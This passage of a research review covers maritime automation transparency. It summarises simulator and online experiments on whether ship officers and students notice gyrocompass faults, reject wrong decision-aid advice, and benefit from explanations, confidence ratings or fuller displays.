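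The drop in trust may be useful because it comes when a supervisor most needs to check the plan. A display that removed all doubt at that point could make checking less likely. Researchers studying transparency would therefore learn more by recording what people check during the manoeuvre than by asking for a single trust rating afterwards.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey that 66 people completed between December 2025 and April 2026. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Participants imagined they were a ship's master arriving on the bridge after the officer on watch had called them late. They looked at still chart and AIS images and described what they saw and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for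 how important speed and rudder had been to that decision.

Trust was almost the same after a simple encounter and a crowded one, and participants generally disagreed that the assistant had changed their minds. These results do not rule out an effect of explanations, because the assistant was always right and the participants' own answers mostly matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change them. The explanations also gave little information. A score could show that the rudder mattered more than the speed, but not which ship the assistant was avoiding or which rule it had applied.

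The survey also revealed a measurement problem. Answers to the trust questionnaire were highly consistent, meaning that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. Answers to the eight questions about explanations were much less consistent, and a statistical analysis split the questions into three factors. People can find an explanation easy to understand without finding it useful or being willing to act on it, so a single score for "explanation quality" would hide differences that designers need to see.

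### Feeling informed and intervening correctly

A simulator experiment published in 2024 examined what supervisors did. Its set-up closely matches the mock-up that Madsen and two colleagues described in 2023, and the trials are probably the same. Seven navigators each went through eight encounters and saw only a proposed route on the chart. The system notified them when it detected a difficult situation and waited one to two minutes before acting. Such notifications spare people a long, boring watch, but they work only if the software detects the difficulty.

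Independent experts had decided beforehand whether each encounter called for an intervention. This made it possible to calculate two rates for every navigator:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of necessary interventions that the navigator made in time.
- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable manoeuvres that the navigator left alone.

Researchers need to measure both sensitivity and specificity, because a navigator who takes over every time has perfect sensitivity and no specificity. One participant came close to this, overriding all four poor manoeuvres but also three of the four good ones. Another intervened in only two of the eight encounters and so must have let at least two of the poor manoeuvres go ahead. A display that made everyone more willing to accept the software's plan would help the first navigator and harm the second.

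Across the whole group, navigators missed necessary interventions as often as they made unnecessary ones, and the published results imply at least seven of each. They therefore failed to intervene in time in at least a quarter of the 28 trials that required it. They did well in simple traffic and worse as traffic became more complex.

In one encounter, five of the seven navigators took over although the experts considered the plan acceptable. A ferry had given way to a larger cruise ship when the rules required it to stand on, so the traffic was not behaving as a navigator would expect. Two of the five interventions brought the ships into a close-quarters situation. The navigators involved did not realise this, even afterwards, and believed their awareness had been good.

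After the trials, the navigators rated how well they had understood the system's reasoning. These ratings had no clear connection with how often they intervened or whether they were right to do so. With only seven navigators, a moderate connection could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings, such as the one by Jose and colleagues, because a supervisor can feel well informed and make the wrong decision.

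To test directly whether more transparency would have helped, the researchers suggested running the same encounters with and without marks on the ships that the system has taken into account. In some of these encounters, the system would miss a ship. If the marks helped, navigators would take over more often with them than without them when the system had missed a ship, and no more often when it hadn't.

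## Experiments on how often officers notice faults with ordinary displays

To judge whether a transparency layer helps, researchers need to know what officers notice without one. The most direct evidence comes from Newcastle University, where researchers planted a compass fault in a simulated watch and recorded who reacted. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) reports that 18 of the 60 officers and cadets (30%) recognised the fault.

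### A compass that kept reading the right course

*Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024) describes the same experiment in more detail. Each participant stood a 30-minute watch alone on the simulated bridge of a large container ship. The ship was heading west (270 degrees) at 18 knots on autopilot, with two other ships 7 and 18 miles away. Participants had a workbook of quizzes and forms to fill in, to imitate the paperwork of a real watch, and routine alarms sounded every five minutes. They could change course, call the captain or ask for a lookout.

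After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass, which gives the ship's heading relative to true north, began to drift upward by one degree a minute. The autopilot was set to keep the compass reading at 270, so it slowly turned the ship to port to offset the drift. After 30 minutes the compass still read 270, but the ship was heading about 253.

| Where the officer could look or listen | What there was to notice if nobody intervened |
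|---|---|
| Radar, using the first gyrocompass | A steady heading of 270 |
| Radar, switched to the second gyrocompass | A heading of about 253 by the end |
| ECDIS | A heading of 252.7 by the end, in agreement with the second gyrocompass |
| Magnetic compass | Clicking as the ship turned |
| Windows | Movement of the clouds, the wake and the other ships |

Much as on the Royal Majesty, evidence of the fault was available on the bridge, but an officer who glanced at the radar saw the ship's intended heading.

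As a final prompt, an alarm sounded 750 seconds after the fault began, to warn that the ship was too far to one side of its route. Chan gives the limit for this cross-track alarm as 1 nautical mile, but the ship can't have been that far off. For a ship that turns steadily, the distance off track is

(v / ω) × (1 − cos θ)

where v is its speed, ω its rate of turn in radians and θ the angle it has turned through. Here v is 0.3 miles a minute, ω is 0.01745 radians a minute, and θ had reached 12.5 degrees when the alarm sounded. The ship was then about 0.4 miles off its track, and it would have taken another seven minutes to reach one mile, by which time the exercise was over. The researchers evidently set the alarm to go off at the 25-minute mark. An officer at sea with a one-mile limit would have had to wait longer for a warning, so in this respect the experiment was generous.

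### Who noticed, and who found the cause

Nine of the 18 people who recognised the fault did so before the alarm. The fastest took 399 seconds, by which time the ship was nearly seven degrees off course. With 60 participants, the true recognition rate for similar seafarers could plausibly be between 20% and 43%. This rate also covers only the first seventeen and a half minutes of a fault, whereas a real watch lasts about four hours. Three more participants wrote the fault in the logbook but took no further action, and at sea the next officer might have read the entry.

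The experiment was designed mainly to compare two kinds of training. Just before the exercise, half the participants watched a five-minute "behavioural" video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. The other half watched a technical video of the same length about the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how each could be adapted for autonomous navigation. Each group had 15 qualified officers and 15 cadets with at least a year at sea. The counts below were derived from the published percentages and significance tests.

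| Group (15 people each) | Recognised the fault | Of these, before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers, behavioural video | 10 | 6 |
| Cadets, behavioural video | 5 | 2 |
| Qualified officers, technical video | 3 | 1 |
| Cadets, technical video | 0 | 0 |

Half of those who watched the behavioural video recognised the fault, compared with a tenth of those who watched the technical one. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Officers did better than cadets who had watched the same video, but with 15 people in each group, neither of these differences between officers and cadets was statistically significant.

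Every participant saw one of the videos, so the experiment can't show whether the gap arose because the behavioural video helped or because the technical one did harm. The technical video was about how useful the autopilot could be, and might well have made people more inclined to trust it. The behavioural video warned people about complacency just minutes before they sat down in front of an autopilot, a strong hint that something might go wrong. The Newcastle researchers acknowledge that an officer at sea would have had the training much longer ago, and suggest repeating the test an hour, a day or a week after the video.

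Far fewer people diagnosed the fault than recognised it. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the participant called the captain, switched the autopilot to the second gyrocompass and asked the engine crew to test the steering gear. Three of the 60 did all of this. That standard seems too strict, because someone who has switched to the other compass has probably worked out that the first one is wrong. Counting all eight people who switched would raise the diagnosis rate from 5% to 13%.

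Those eight included all three people who had recognised the fault after the technical video, but only five of the 15 who had recognised it after the behavioural one. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the idea that being on guard helps people notice a fault and knowing the equipment helps them trace it. If so, officers would need both kinds of training.

### Good awareness scores and a missed fault

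After the exercise, participants answered questions about their own ship's speed and heading, the other ships, the alarms and any faults, which gave an awareness score out of nine. All four groups averaged more than five. The 42 of 60 participants who had missed the fault, a failing compass, scored slightly higher than those who had recognised it, although the difference was not significant. Awareness scores alone would not have shown that most participants had missed the fault.

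The questionnaire was fairly crude. Participants answered it from memory at the end, and Chan concludes that it needs further development. But the result is what one would expect if the questions mostly covered things the faulty compass did not affect, such as speed and the number of ships nearby.

NASA-TLX workload ratings were also about the same whether or not people recognised the fault, so there is no sign that those who missed it were busier or that recognising it took noticeably more effort.

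The answers about trust were contradictory. People who had recognised the fault said they trusted familiar automated systems less, but agreed more strongly that they would rely on such systems when tired. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions confused people. People also answered after the fault, so catching the autopilot going off course may itself have lowered their trust in autopilots.

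### Why the alarm worked for one fault and not the other

An earlier Newcastle experiment helps explain why so many people ignored the cross-track alarm. In *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman, 2020), 50 seafarers each did three 20-minute exercises on a simulated bulk carrier. In one, the gyrocompass drifted by three degrees a minute. In another, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard by itself. Both faults turned the ship off course and eventually set off an alarm, but the compass still worked during the rudder fault, so the radar showed the turn. The third exercise had no navigation fault, only repeated fire alarm tests.

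Chan's thesis gives the results, shown here next to those from the 2025 experiment.

| | Rudder fault, 50 people | Compass fault, same 50 people | Compass fault, 60 people (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed before the alarm | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| Noticed after the alarm | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Did not notice | 5 | 35 | 42 |
| Share of those still unaware who responded to the alarm | 79% | 17% | 18% |

The last row is the most useful for display design. When the rudder failed, nearly four in five of the people who had not yet noticed reacted once the alarm sounded, compared with about one in six when the compass failed. After a rudder failure, an officer who hears the off-course alarm and looks at the radar will see the ship turning. After a compass failure, the officer will see the ship on its ordered heading and can easily conclude that the alarm is false.

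The comparison is imperfect because the rudder fault turned the ship faster, setting off the alarm in about four minutes instead of seven, and because the rudder exercise took place at night, when stars moving past the window may have been easy to spot. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 79% and 17%. Chan blames alarm fatigue for part of the poor response in the later experiment, where routine alarms sounded throughout. Alarm fatigue can't be the full explanation, because the response to the compass fault was about as poor in the earlier experiment, where the compass exercise had no such schedule of routine alarms.

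In 2022 the group published a separate analysis of 28 seafarers, half of them qualified officers and half cadets near the end of their training. Twelve (43%) noticed the compass fault, seven of them before the alarm. The fastest person in each sample was an officer who took 213 seconds, so these 28 were probably among the 50, and their result should not be counted separately. Their rate was higher than the 30% for the full 50, perhaps because the larger group included cadets who had not yet been to sea.

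In the smaller sample of 28, nearly everyone who completed more than half of the paperwork missed the fault, which suggested that paperwork was distracting them. The 2025 experiment found no significant link overall between the amount of paperwork completed and noticing the fault, and the people who completed the most and the least both missed it. Nine of the 12 people in the smaller sample who noticed the fault had done the fire alarm exercise first, and the researchers thought this might have left them more alert.

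The 2025 experiment also gave participants more time to find the subtle fault, 17.5 minutes instead of 11, and still only 30% recognised it. But the compass drifted at a third of the previous speed, so the ship had turned slightly less by the end than before. A longer exercise with the original drift speed would be a fairer test of whether people needed more time.

### Highlighting what has changed

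A display could point out slow changes that officers might miss. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Twente. Their task was dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to hold a vessel or floating platform in place while an operator watches for failures that could let it drift away.

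The 22 participants were students with no experience of the job. They watched nine numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. At the end of each five-minute scenario an alarm sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel, using rules they had learned and could still consult. In half the scenarios, they were interrupted for about the last two minutes by an unrelated memory and attention task, and saw the display again only when the alarm sounded. In half of the interrupted scenarios and half of the uninterrupted ones, arrows marked the numbers that had risen or fallen significantly. Each participant did three scenarios in each of the four conditions.

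| | Correct without arrows | Correct with arrows | Mental effort without arrows (0–150) | Mental effort with arrows (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout | 80% | 70% | 50 | 53 |
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% | 79 | 67 |

After an interruption, the arrows made people almost as accurate as those who had watched throughout. The arrows also reduced mental effort and raised people's ratings of their own awareness. People responded about two and a half seconds faster with the arrows, in 24 seconds, but those who had watched throughout took only 15. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed people what had changed but did not help them remember what they had been doing.

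The arrows brought no benefit when there was no interruption. Accuracy was 10 points lower with them, though this could easily be chance. The researchers say the arrows increased workload in this condition, and some participants complained about having more to look at. But workload rose by only three points on a 150-point scale, and the paper reports no separate test of this increase. The evidence that the arrows did harm is therefore weak, although the researchers reasonably ask whether such help should be on all the time.

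This matters most for a remote operation centre, where someone may turn to a ship only after an alarm. The experiment is less informative about an officer who has to notice a fault unprompted, because participants knew from the alarm when to decide. The seven navigators in the 2024 simulator experiment were also alerted to difficult situations, but that experiment did not compare displays.

Arrows like these would also miss some faults. In some of the scenarios, a number froze to represent a failed sensor, so there was no change for the software to mark. Similarly, with the Newcastle compass, the heading on the radar stayed at 270 throughout. Software could have marked the growing difference between the two compasses instead, but not with the settings used here, because the arrows responded to changes over five seconds and the Newcastle compass drifted by less than a tenth of a degree in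 that time.

### What steering by autopilot does to awareness

The Newcastle experiments had no group that steered by hand, so they cannot show how much of the problem came from the autopilot. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) compared steering by hand with using an autopilot in a simulator in Berlin. Sixteen students, none with a boating licence, took a small cargo ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, one by hand and the other on autopilot. Half of them also had the light task of responding to occasional beeps. The other half had harder and more frequent tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number.

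The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route and asked SAGAT questions. The autopilot and high workload each lowered awareness, and the effects added up, so people did worst when they were busy and the autopilot was steering. The Newcastle participants with their workbooks were in roughly this position. The researchers found no sign that the autopilot made up for the extra tasks by making the job easier.

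The autopilot had its largest effect on projection, but the two projection questions were about the distance to the next waypoint and how the course would change there. People need to know both when steering by hand but can manage without them when watching an autopilot. The result may therefore reflect which facts people bother to remember more than their ability to foresee trouble. A question about where another ship would be in ten minutes would have been a better test of that ability.

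A more worrying finding for a supervisor is that people were worse at saying how many vessels were close by when the autopilot was on, even though the display marked those vessels in bright red. They were slightly better at naming buildings on the shore, so they were still looking around, but they seem to have paid less attention to what mattered for navigation.

Müller-Plath and colleagues call their Berlin experiment a pilot study. Only eight people experienced each level of workload, and everyone could prepare for the questions because they were repeated. The autopilot never failed, so the lower awareness in this experiment cannot be used to estimate how often people would miss faults. The researchers say their earlier work found no systematic differences between students and professional officers, but they want to repeat the experiment with experts and a larger sample. The 2025 Newcastle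 experiment used professional seafarers and tested fault detection, but did not include a comparison with manual steering.

### Training as a rival to better displays

None of these experiments tested a display of the system's reasoning. With the faulty compass, such a display would have shown the autopilot holding 270 degrees as intended. A layer with both compass readings side by side would have shown a five-degree gap after five minutes, long before the alarm. Software could also have used that gap to trigger an alarm that identified the problem. Few people responded when the radar seemed to contradict the alarm, so telling them which instrument to doubt might help more than making the alarm louder.

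Training is the obvious alternative to a new display, which has to be designed, approved and installed. A five-minute video costs almost nothing and works with the equipment a ship already has. If the behavioural video accounts for most of the gap between 10% and 50%, few displays are likely to improve detection more. But a warning about complacency may wear off after a few uneventful weeks, while a second compass reading stays on the screen. A third of the qualified officers who had just seen the behavioural video still missed the fault, so better displays could help alongside training.

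Researchers could compare transparency displays with the behavioural training by giving officers either an ordinary display or a transparency display, with or without the training, and planting the same fault for everyone. They would need about 90 officers per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 30% to 50%. Each officer could take part only once, because after one hidden fault they would be looking for another.

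## Experiments on rejecting wrong advice

The Newcastle officers had to notice a fault that nobody had mentioned. In most laboratory experiments on transparency, participants have the easier task of accepting or rejecting an action that software recommends. Researchers can deliberately make some recommendations wrong and count how often participants reject them. In nearly all the experiments described here, giving participants more information about the recommendations did not help them reject wrong ones, even where it helped them accept correct ones.

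### What overall accuracy hides

A correct rejection, the refusal of wrong advice, is the only one of the four outcomes named by Chen and colleagues in which someone has caught an error. A good aid rarely gives wrong advice, so correct rejections hardly affect an average over all decisions.

Suppose an aid is right 87% of the time, and its user accepts 71% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose also that there are only two options, so refusing wrong advice means making the right choice. The table shows what happens if a new display raises the acceptance rate to 90% or 100%.

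| Outcome per 100 decisions | Accepts 71% | Accepts 90% | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (right advice accepted) | 61.8 | 78.3 | 87 |
| Disuse (right advice refused) | 25.2 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Misuse (wrong advice accepted) | 9.2 | 11.7 | 13 |
| Correct rejection (wrong advice refused) | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Right choices in total | 65.5 | 79.6 | 87 |

When acceptance rises from 71% to 90%, right choices rise from about 66 to 80 and rejected errors fall from about 4 to 1, but the user is no better at telling good advice from bad. If an experiment measured only overall accuracy, the display would appear to be a success, and a user who never checked anything would score best.

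A user who checks the advice does better than one who always accepts it only if they catch more errors than the number of good recommendations they refuse. With this aid, someone who refuses 10% of the right advice loses 8.7 right choices in every 100, and has to catch two-thirds of the 13 errors to make up for it. If the aid were right 99 times in 100, someone who refused just 2% of its good advice would lose about two right choices, and could not make up for them even by catching the one error. These counts treat both mistakes as equally serious, but at sea an officer who accepts a bad turn may cause a collision, while one who refuses a good turn and makes another safe one loses a little time.

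The figures of 87% and 71% come from a 2020 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues used as their starting point. Its participants accepted 85% of the wrong advice, so they did worse than the indiscriminate user in the table.

### A simplified ship encounter

In the first of two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues had 72 psychology students steer a ship on a plain screen while another ship approached. The students took part online from their own computers for about 45 minutes. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. They could turn 15 or 30 degrees either way but could not change speed. Afterwards they saw a score for passing distance, efficiency and keeping to the rules.

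Thirty-two of the 40 encounters required a manoeuvre, and Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of those. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

Caskade gave each turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of the same three considerations and recommended the turn with the lower total. The version in the 2020 experiment had ignored the collision rules. In the instructions, the researchers told students that the new version took the rules into account, and this explanation was the transparency they wanted to test. They expected it to matter most when Caskade recommended a left turn, which contradicted what the students had learned about passing behind the other ship.

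Students accepted 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in 2020, and 72% of correct recommendations overall, compared with 66%. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the explanation, but the aid had changed as well as the instructions, so either could be responsible. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the 2020 experiment. In its introduction, acceptance in 2020 is 71% overall and 63% for left turns, and compared with those figures, acceptance hardly changed.

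More encouragingly, students correctly rejected wrong advice 32% of the time, up from 15% in the 2020 experiment. This is the only sign in these experiments that an explanation helped people reject wrong advice, but it is weak because it again compares two separate experiments, and the later one had only four errors per student. People in both experiments were also more willing to turn right than left, so a different mix of wrong left and right turns could by itself have changed the rate.

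Even after the explanation, students accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Assuming that every refusal meant turning the other way, they chose the better direction in about 67% of the encounters that required a manoeuvre. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have chosen the better direction in 87.5% of them.

It is also unclear how dangerous the wrong advice was. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if the other turn had a better combined score, so a "wrong" turn could still leave a safe distance. In this experiment, the ships passed about as far apart when the advice was wrong as when it was right. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed at an average distance of about 57 pixels, and those who refused it at about 21, so refusing it was riskier unless the published table has its rows reversed. The paper also contradicts itself on whether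 passing distances improved on those of 2020.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments in which the errors are much easier to define. A student chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission by comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The screen shows how much each factor matters for the mission. A map shows conditions along the route, such as rain, that change the vehicles' figures. A decision aid called the Recommender makes the same comparison and recommends a vehicle.

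When the Recommender is wrong, it has missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. For example, it might add only 10 minutes to a vehicle's journey for a condition that adds 14. The fuller display shows the Recommender's figures as bars, with a symbol for each condition it has taken into account. A missed condition therefore has no symbol, much as an undetected ship would have no green circle in van de Merwe and colleagues' acquisition layer. The map always shows the correct information, so a careful student can find every error.

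Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a basic display and half with the fuller one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the right advice instead of 86%, decided in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and rated their workload 4.2 instead of 4.5 on a ten-point scale. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice with the fuller display and 72% with the basic one.

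The title is accurate about the measure the researchers used, but it could mislead someone interested in faults. They measured accuracy by d′, a statistic for how well people tell right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was 1.08 − (−0.58) = 1.66 with the basic display and 1.34 − (−0.61) = 1.95 with the fuller one. The published values, which average over individuals, are 1.81 and 2.15. Nearly all the increase in the group-average calculation comes from the first term, which reflects acceptance of right advice.

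Students had become better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to accept advice of either kind. Both changes led them to accept more of the right advice, but the two effects cancelled out when the advice was wrong. If the inclination to accept had stayed the same, the improvement in d′ would have raised correct rejections from 72% to about 77%. A ship's display that improved understanding could have the same two effects, and its designers would then see no benefit when the advice was wrong, the case that matters most for safety.

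### Confidence ratings

An aid could also help people by showing when its advice is doubtful. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. This time the aid was wrong on eight of the 32 manoeuvres. The confidence ratings had no significant effect on acceptance, passing distance or trust.

Students accepted 60.6% of the wrong advice with the ratings and 51.3% without them. This difference could easily be due to chance, but each group had only about 28 people, so the experiment cannot rule out that the ratings made students much more likely to accept wrong advice. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

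The confidence ratings may not have helped because they understated how much the advice varied in reliability. In the hardest encounters, Caskade showed a confidence of 65–69% and was right in seven of 12. In the easiest, it showed 75–80% and was right in all nine. The ratings therefore spanned only 15 points, while reliability varied by about 40, and students had no way of knowing that advice rated above 74% was always right. Across both groups, they refused about a fifth of the advice in the nine easiest encounters.

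Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching students what the labels meant. For about half the students, the Recommender labelled its advice "highly confident", meaning 90% likely to be right, or "somewhat confident", meaning 60%. The labels still made no difference overall. Students who saw them rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 73% for students who didn't.

Participants did use the confidence labels, though. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when it was labelled "somewhat confident" and only 64% when it was labelled "highly confident". They also decided more slowly and reported more workload when confidence was low, which suggests that they were checking more. But they rejected more good advice in those cases too, which roughly offset the gain. The fuller display did not significantly reduce the effect of a "highly confident" label on how often they rejected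 wrong advice.

This is a bad result for faults that the software cannot detect, such as an error in another ship's AIS data, because a "highly confident" label would discourage operators from checking when they needed to.

Confidence displays worked better in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when they were shown confidence information that changed over time. Low confidence meant that the aid was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by refusing all low-confidence advice. Some did, and so also refused advice that was right. An aid that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the user can check its advice, so a "somewhat confident" label is useful only to someone with the time and means to do so.

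### Rare errors and less checking

The more often an aid is right, the less reason people have to check it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transparency could counteract this. The 193 participants, mostly students, used a Recommender that was right on either 65% or 90% of missions, with medium or high transparency.

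High transparency prevented the disuse that came with the less reliable aid. It also cut decision times from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale. But it did not prevent misuse of the more reliable aid. People with high transparency rejected wrong advice 76% of the time when the aid was often wrong, but 65% of the time when it was rarely wrong. With medium transparency and the more reliable aid, the rate was 67%.

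People may have stopped reading the reasons closely once they trusted the aid, which would explain the drop from 76% to 65%. The evidence for this is modest, because the overall test did not find that transparency changed the effect of reliability, and the experiment did not record where people looked. The decision times do fit this explanation, since people were fastest when they had both a reliable aid and a full display.

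Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured how much people checked advice. In a similar vehicle task, participants could check the advice with a calculator but lost money each time they used it. Greater transparency made them use it less, but did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. This fits the prediction that people check less when a plan comes with reasons. Checking less may also have been sensible, if the display already showed what they would have calculated.

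Loft and colleagues did find that people checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice when more money depended on a decision, though they also reported higher workload. A ship's officer has far more at stake than a student, and so might reject more wrong advice. However, a later experiment from Western Australia, which put money at stake in the same way, found no effect of risk on how accurately people used the advice.

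### Reasons without a recommendation

People might examine the evidence more closely if the software did not recommend anything. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of extra information and recommendations separately. In the study, 142 students received no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, each with and without a recommendation. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

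Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. They were also faster with a recommendation, taking 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4, and reported no difference in workload. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Students took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with a medium amount and, unexpectedly, 15.7 with the most. Workload followed the same pattern, at 51, 59 and 53 points out of 100. The medium display showed only the final scores, while the fullest one also showed how the aid had reached them, which probably made the scores quicker to check.

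These figures combine all decisions, so they do not show whether the recommendation made errors harder to catch. Students with extra information also had to report after each mission whether that information was accurate. They were right 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the researchers expected, but too small to matter much in practice.

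The information was inaccurate in about a third of the missions, and the students scored high enough that they must have noticed at least three-quarters of the inaccuracies, even if every mistake they made was a failure to notice one. They knew the question would come after every mission, which probably prompted them to check, as SAGAT questions about faults can. A display could similarly prompt the supervisor to confirm that a particular target or sensor is right. But over a long watch with no faults, officers might start answering without looking, as they do with nuisance alarms.

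### Letting people choose how much to see

Van de Merwe and colleagues' layers let a supervisor start with the plan and open the reasoning when necessary. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. People who choose to open a fuller display might read it more carefully than people who always have it in front of them.

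In the first experiment, students saw the mission for six seconds without the recommendation, then chose a display. In the second, they started with the basic display and could click to open the fuller one at any time. The Recommender was right 80% of the time in both experiments. Being able to choose the display did not significantly improve correct rejections in either experiment, compared with either fixed display. It increased workload in the first experiment but not in the second, where decision times did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display.

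Students opened the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. It opened without a wait and added little clutter, yet 12 of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never used it. They tended to open it on missions they found harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the Recommender could also miss a condition on a mission that looked easy, just as collision avoidance software could miss a ship on what appears to be an empty sea.

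The fixed displays helped less here than in the group's earlier work. In the second experiment, the fuller display improved d′ only among students who used it in the last of the three blocks, after 100 missions of practice. This suggests that short experiments may underestimate how much a transparency display helps someone who uses it every day. But when the researchers pooled six of their experiments, they again found more hits and no reliable change in correct rejections.

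Another attempt to make people more discerning also failed. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) combined transparency with feedback meant to match people's trust to the aid's performance. Transparency improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload, but the feedback did not improve accuracy further.

### A convincing reason for the wrong answer

In the vehicle task, the fuller display contains evidence of the aid's mistakes. But an explanation can also repeat a mistake more persuasively. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed results from 126 people who did a simplified naval task online. Six other ships moved each time the participant's ship moved, and one of them was either hunting or shadowing the participant's ship. The participant had to identify that ship and work out which of the two it was doing. An aid highlighted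 the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time.

Half the participants also saw a reason for the aid's choice, for example that a ship had been shadowing theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves. The aid used the same count to choose its suspect, so if an innocent ship happened to move in step with the participant's, the coincidence would appear in the explanation as evidence.

People accepted 74% of the wrong advice when it came with an explanation and 68% when it did not. Neither this difference nor any difference in accuracy was significant. Trust in the aid was higher with the explanation, rising from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants paused for longer when the explanation first appeared, so they had probably read it.

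Unlike in the vehicle task, someone who correctly rejected the aid's suspect in this task could still make a mistake, because they had five other ships to consider.

### How far the results carry to ships

The rates of correct rejection differ much more between tasks than between displays.

| Experiment | How often the aid was right | Addition tested | Wrong advice rejected without it | Wrong advice rejected with it |
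|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment, compared with 2020 | 87.5% | Explanation of the algorithm beforehand | 15% | 32% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 75% | Confidence ratings | 49% | 39% |
| Patton and colleagues | 87% | Reason for each recommendation | 32% | 26% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 75% | Fuller display | 72% | 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 75% | Confidence labels | 73% | 72% |
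| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023, reliable aid | 90% | Fuller display | 67% | 65% |

People rejected less than half of the wrong advice under every condition in the two ship tasks, but about two-thirds or more in the vehicle task. A likely reason is that people in the vehicle task could check the advice by comparing the aid's figures with the map. In the ship tasks, Pharmer and colleagues' students had a few seconds to judge a turn by eye, and Patton and colleagues' participants had to remember how six ships had moved. The Western Australian students in the vehicle task also had longer training and a cash bonus, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it points towards giving supervisors independent evidence, such as a separate radar track next to the software's, before adding more reasons for the software's plan.

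Nearly all the participants in the vehicle and collision tasks were students. Experienced navigators might recognise a bad manoeuvre immediately, without calculating anything, and might read a display differently. In the vehicle task, the fuller display usually made decisions faster, but van de Merwe and colleagues' 34 navigators took longer to understand a system that showed its reasoning. Bars and symbols may save students time by doing arithmetic for them, whereas showing the reasons for a ship's manoeuvre may not save time.

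Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it should be at sea. Participants encountered it several times an hour and had been told to expect it. In the vehicle and collision tasks, they also received feedback on their performance after each decision. Supervisors at sea get little such feedback. If the software turns too late but the other ship happens to slow down, nobody may learn that the advice was poor. Supervisors at sea may well therefore reject a smaller share of wrong advice than the participants did.

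Every trial also required a decision. A decision aid on a ship's bridge may require one too, but a collision avoidance system that manoeuvres by itself does not. Its supervisor can miss a fault by doing nothing, as the Newcastle participants did when the compass drifted. Gegoff et al. and Tatasciore et al. both point out that many operators supervise automation that acts by itself, instead of responding to its proposals.

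A ship's officer has some advantages over the participants. In an encounter like the crossing described earlier, the officer has 22 minutes before the closest approach, while participants had 25 seconds before the trial ended. The officer can also call the other ship or ask a colleague.

But the students in the vehicle task could look for mistakes in the Recommender's reasoning by comparing its calculation with a map on the same screen that was always right. An officer may not have that advantage. None of these experiments included a fault, such as a wrong GPS position, that would have put the same error in both the map and the calculation.

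## Reviews across industries, and the nuclear control room studies

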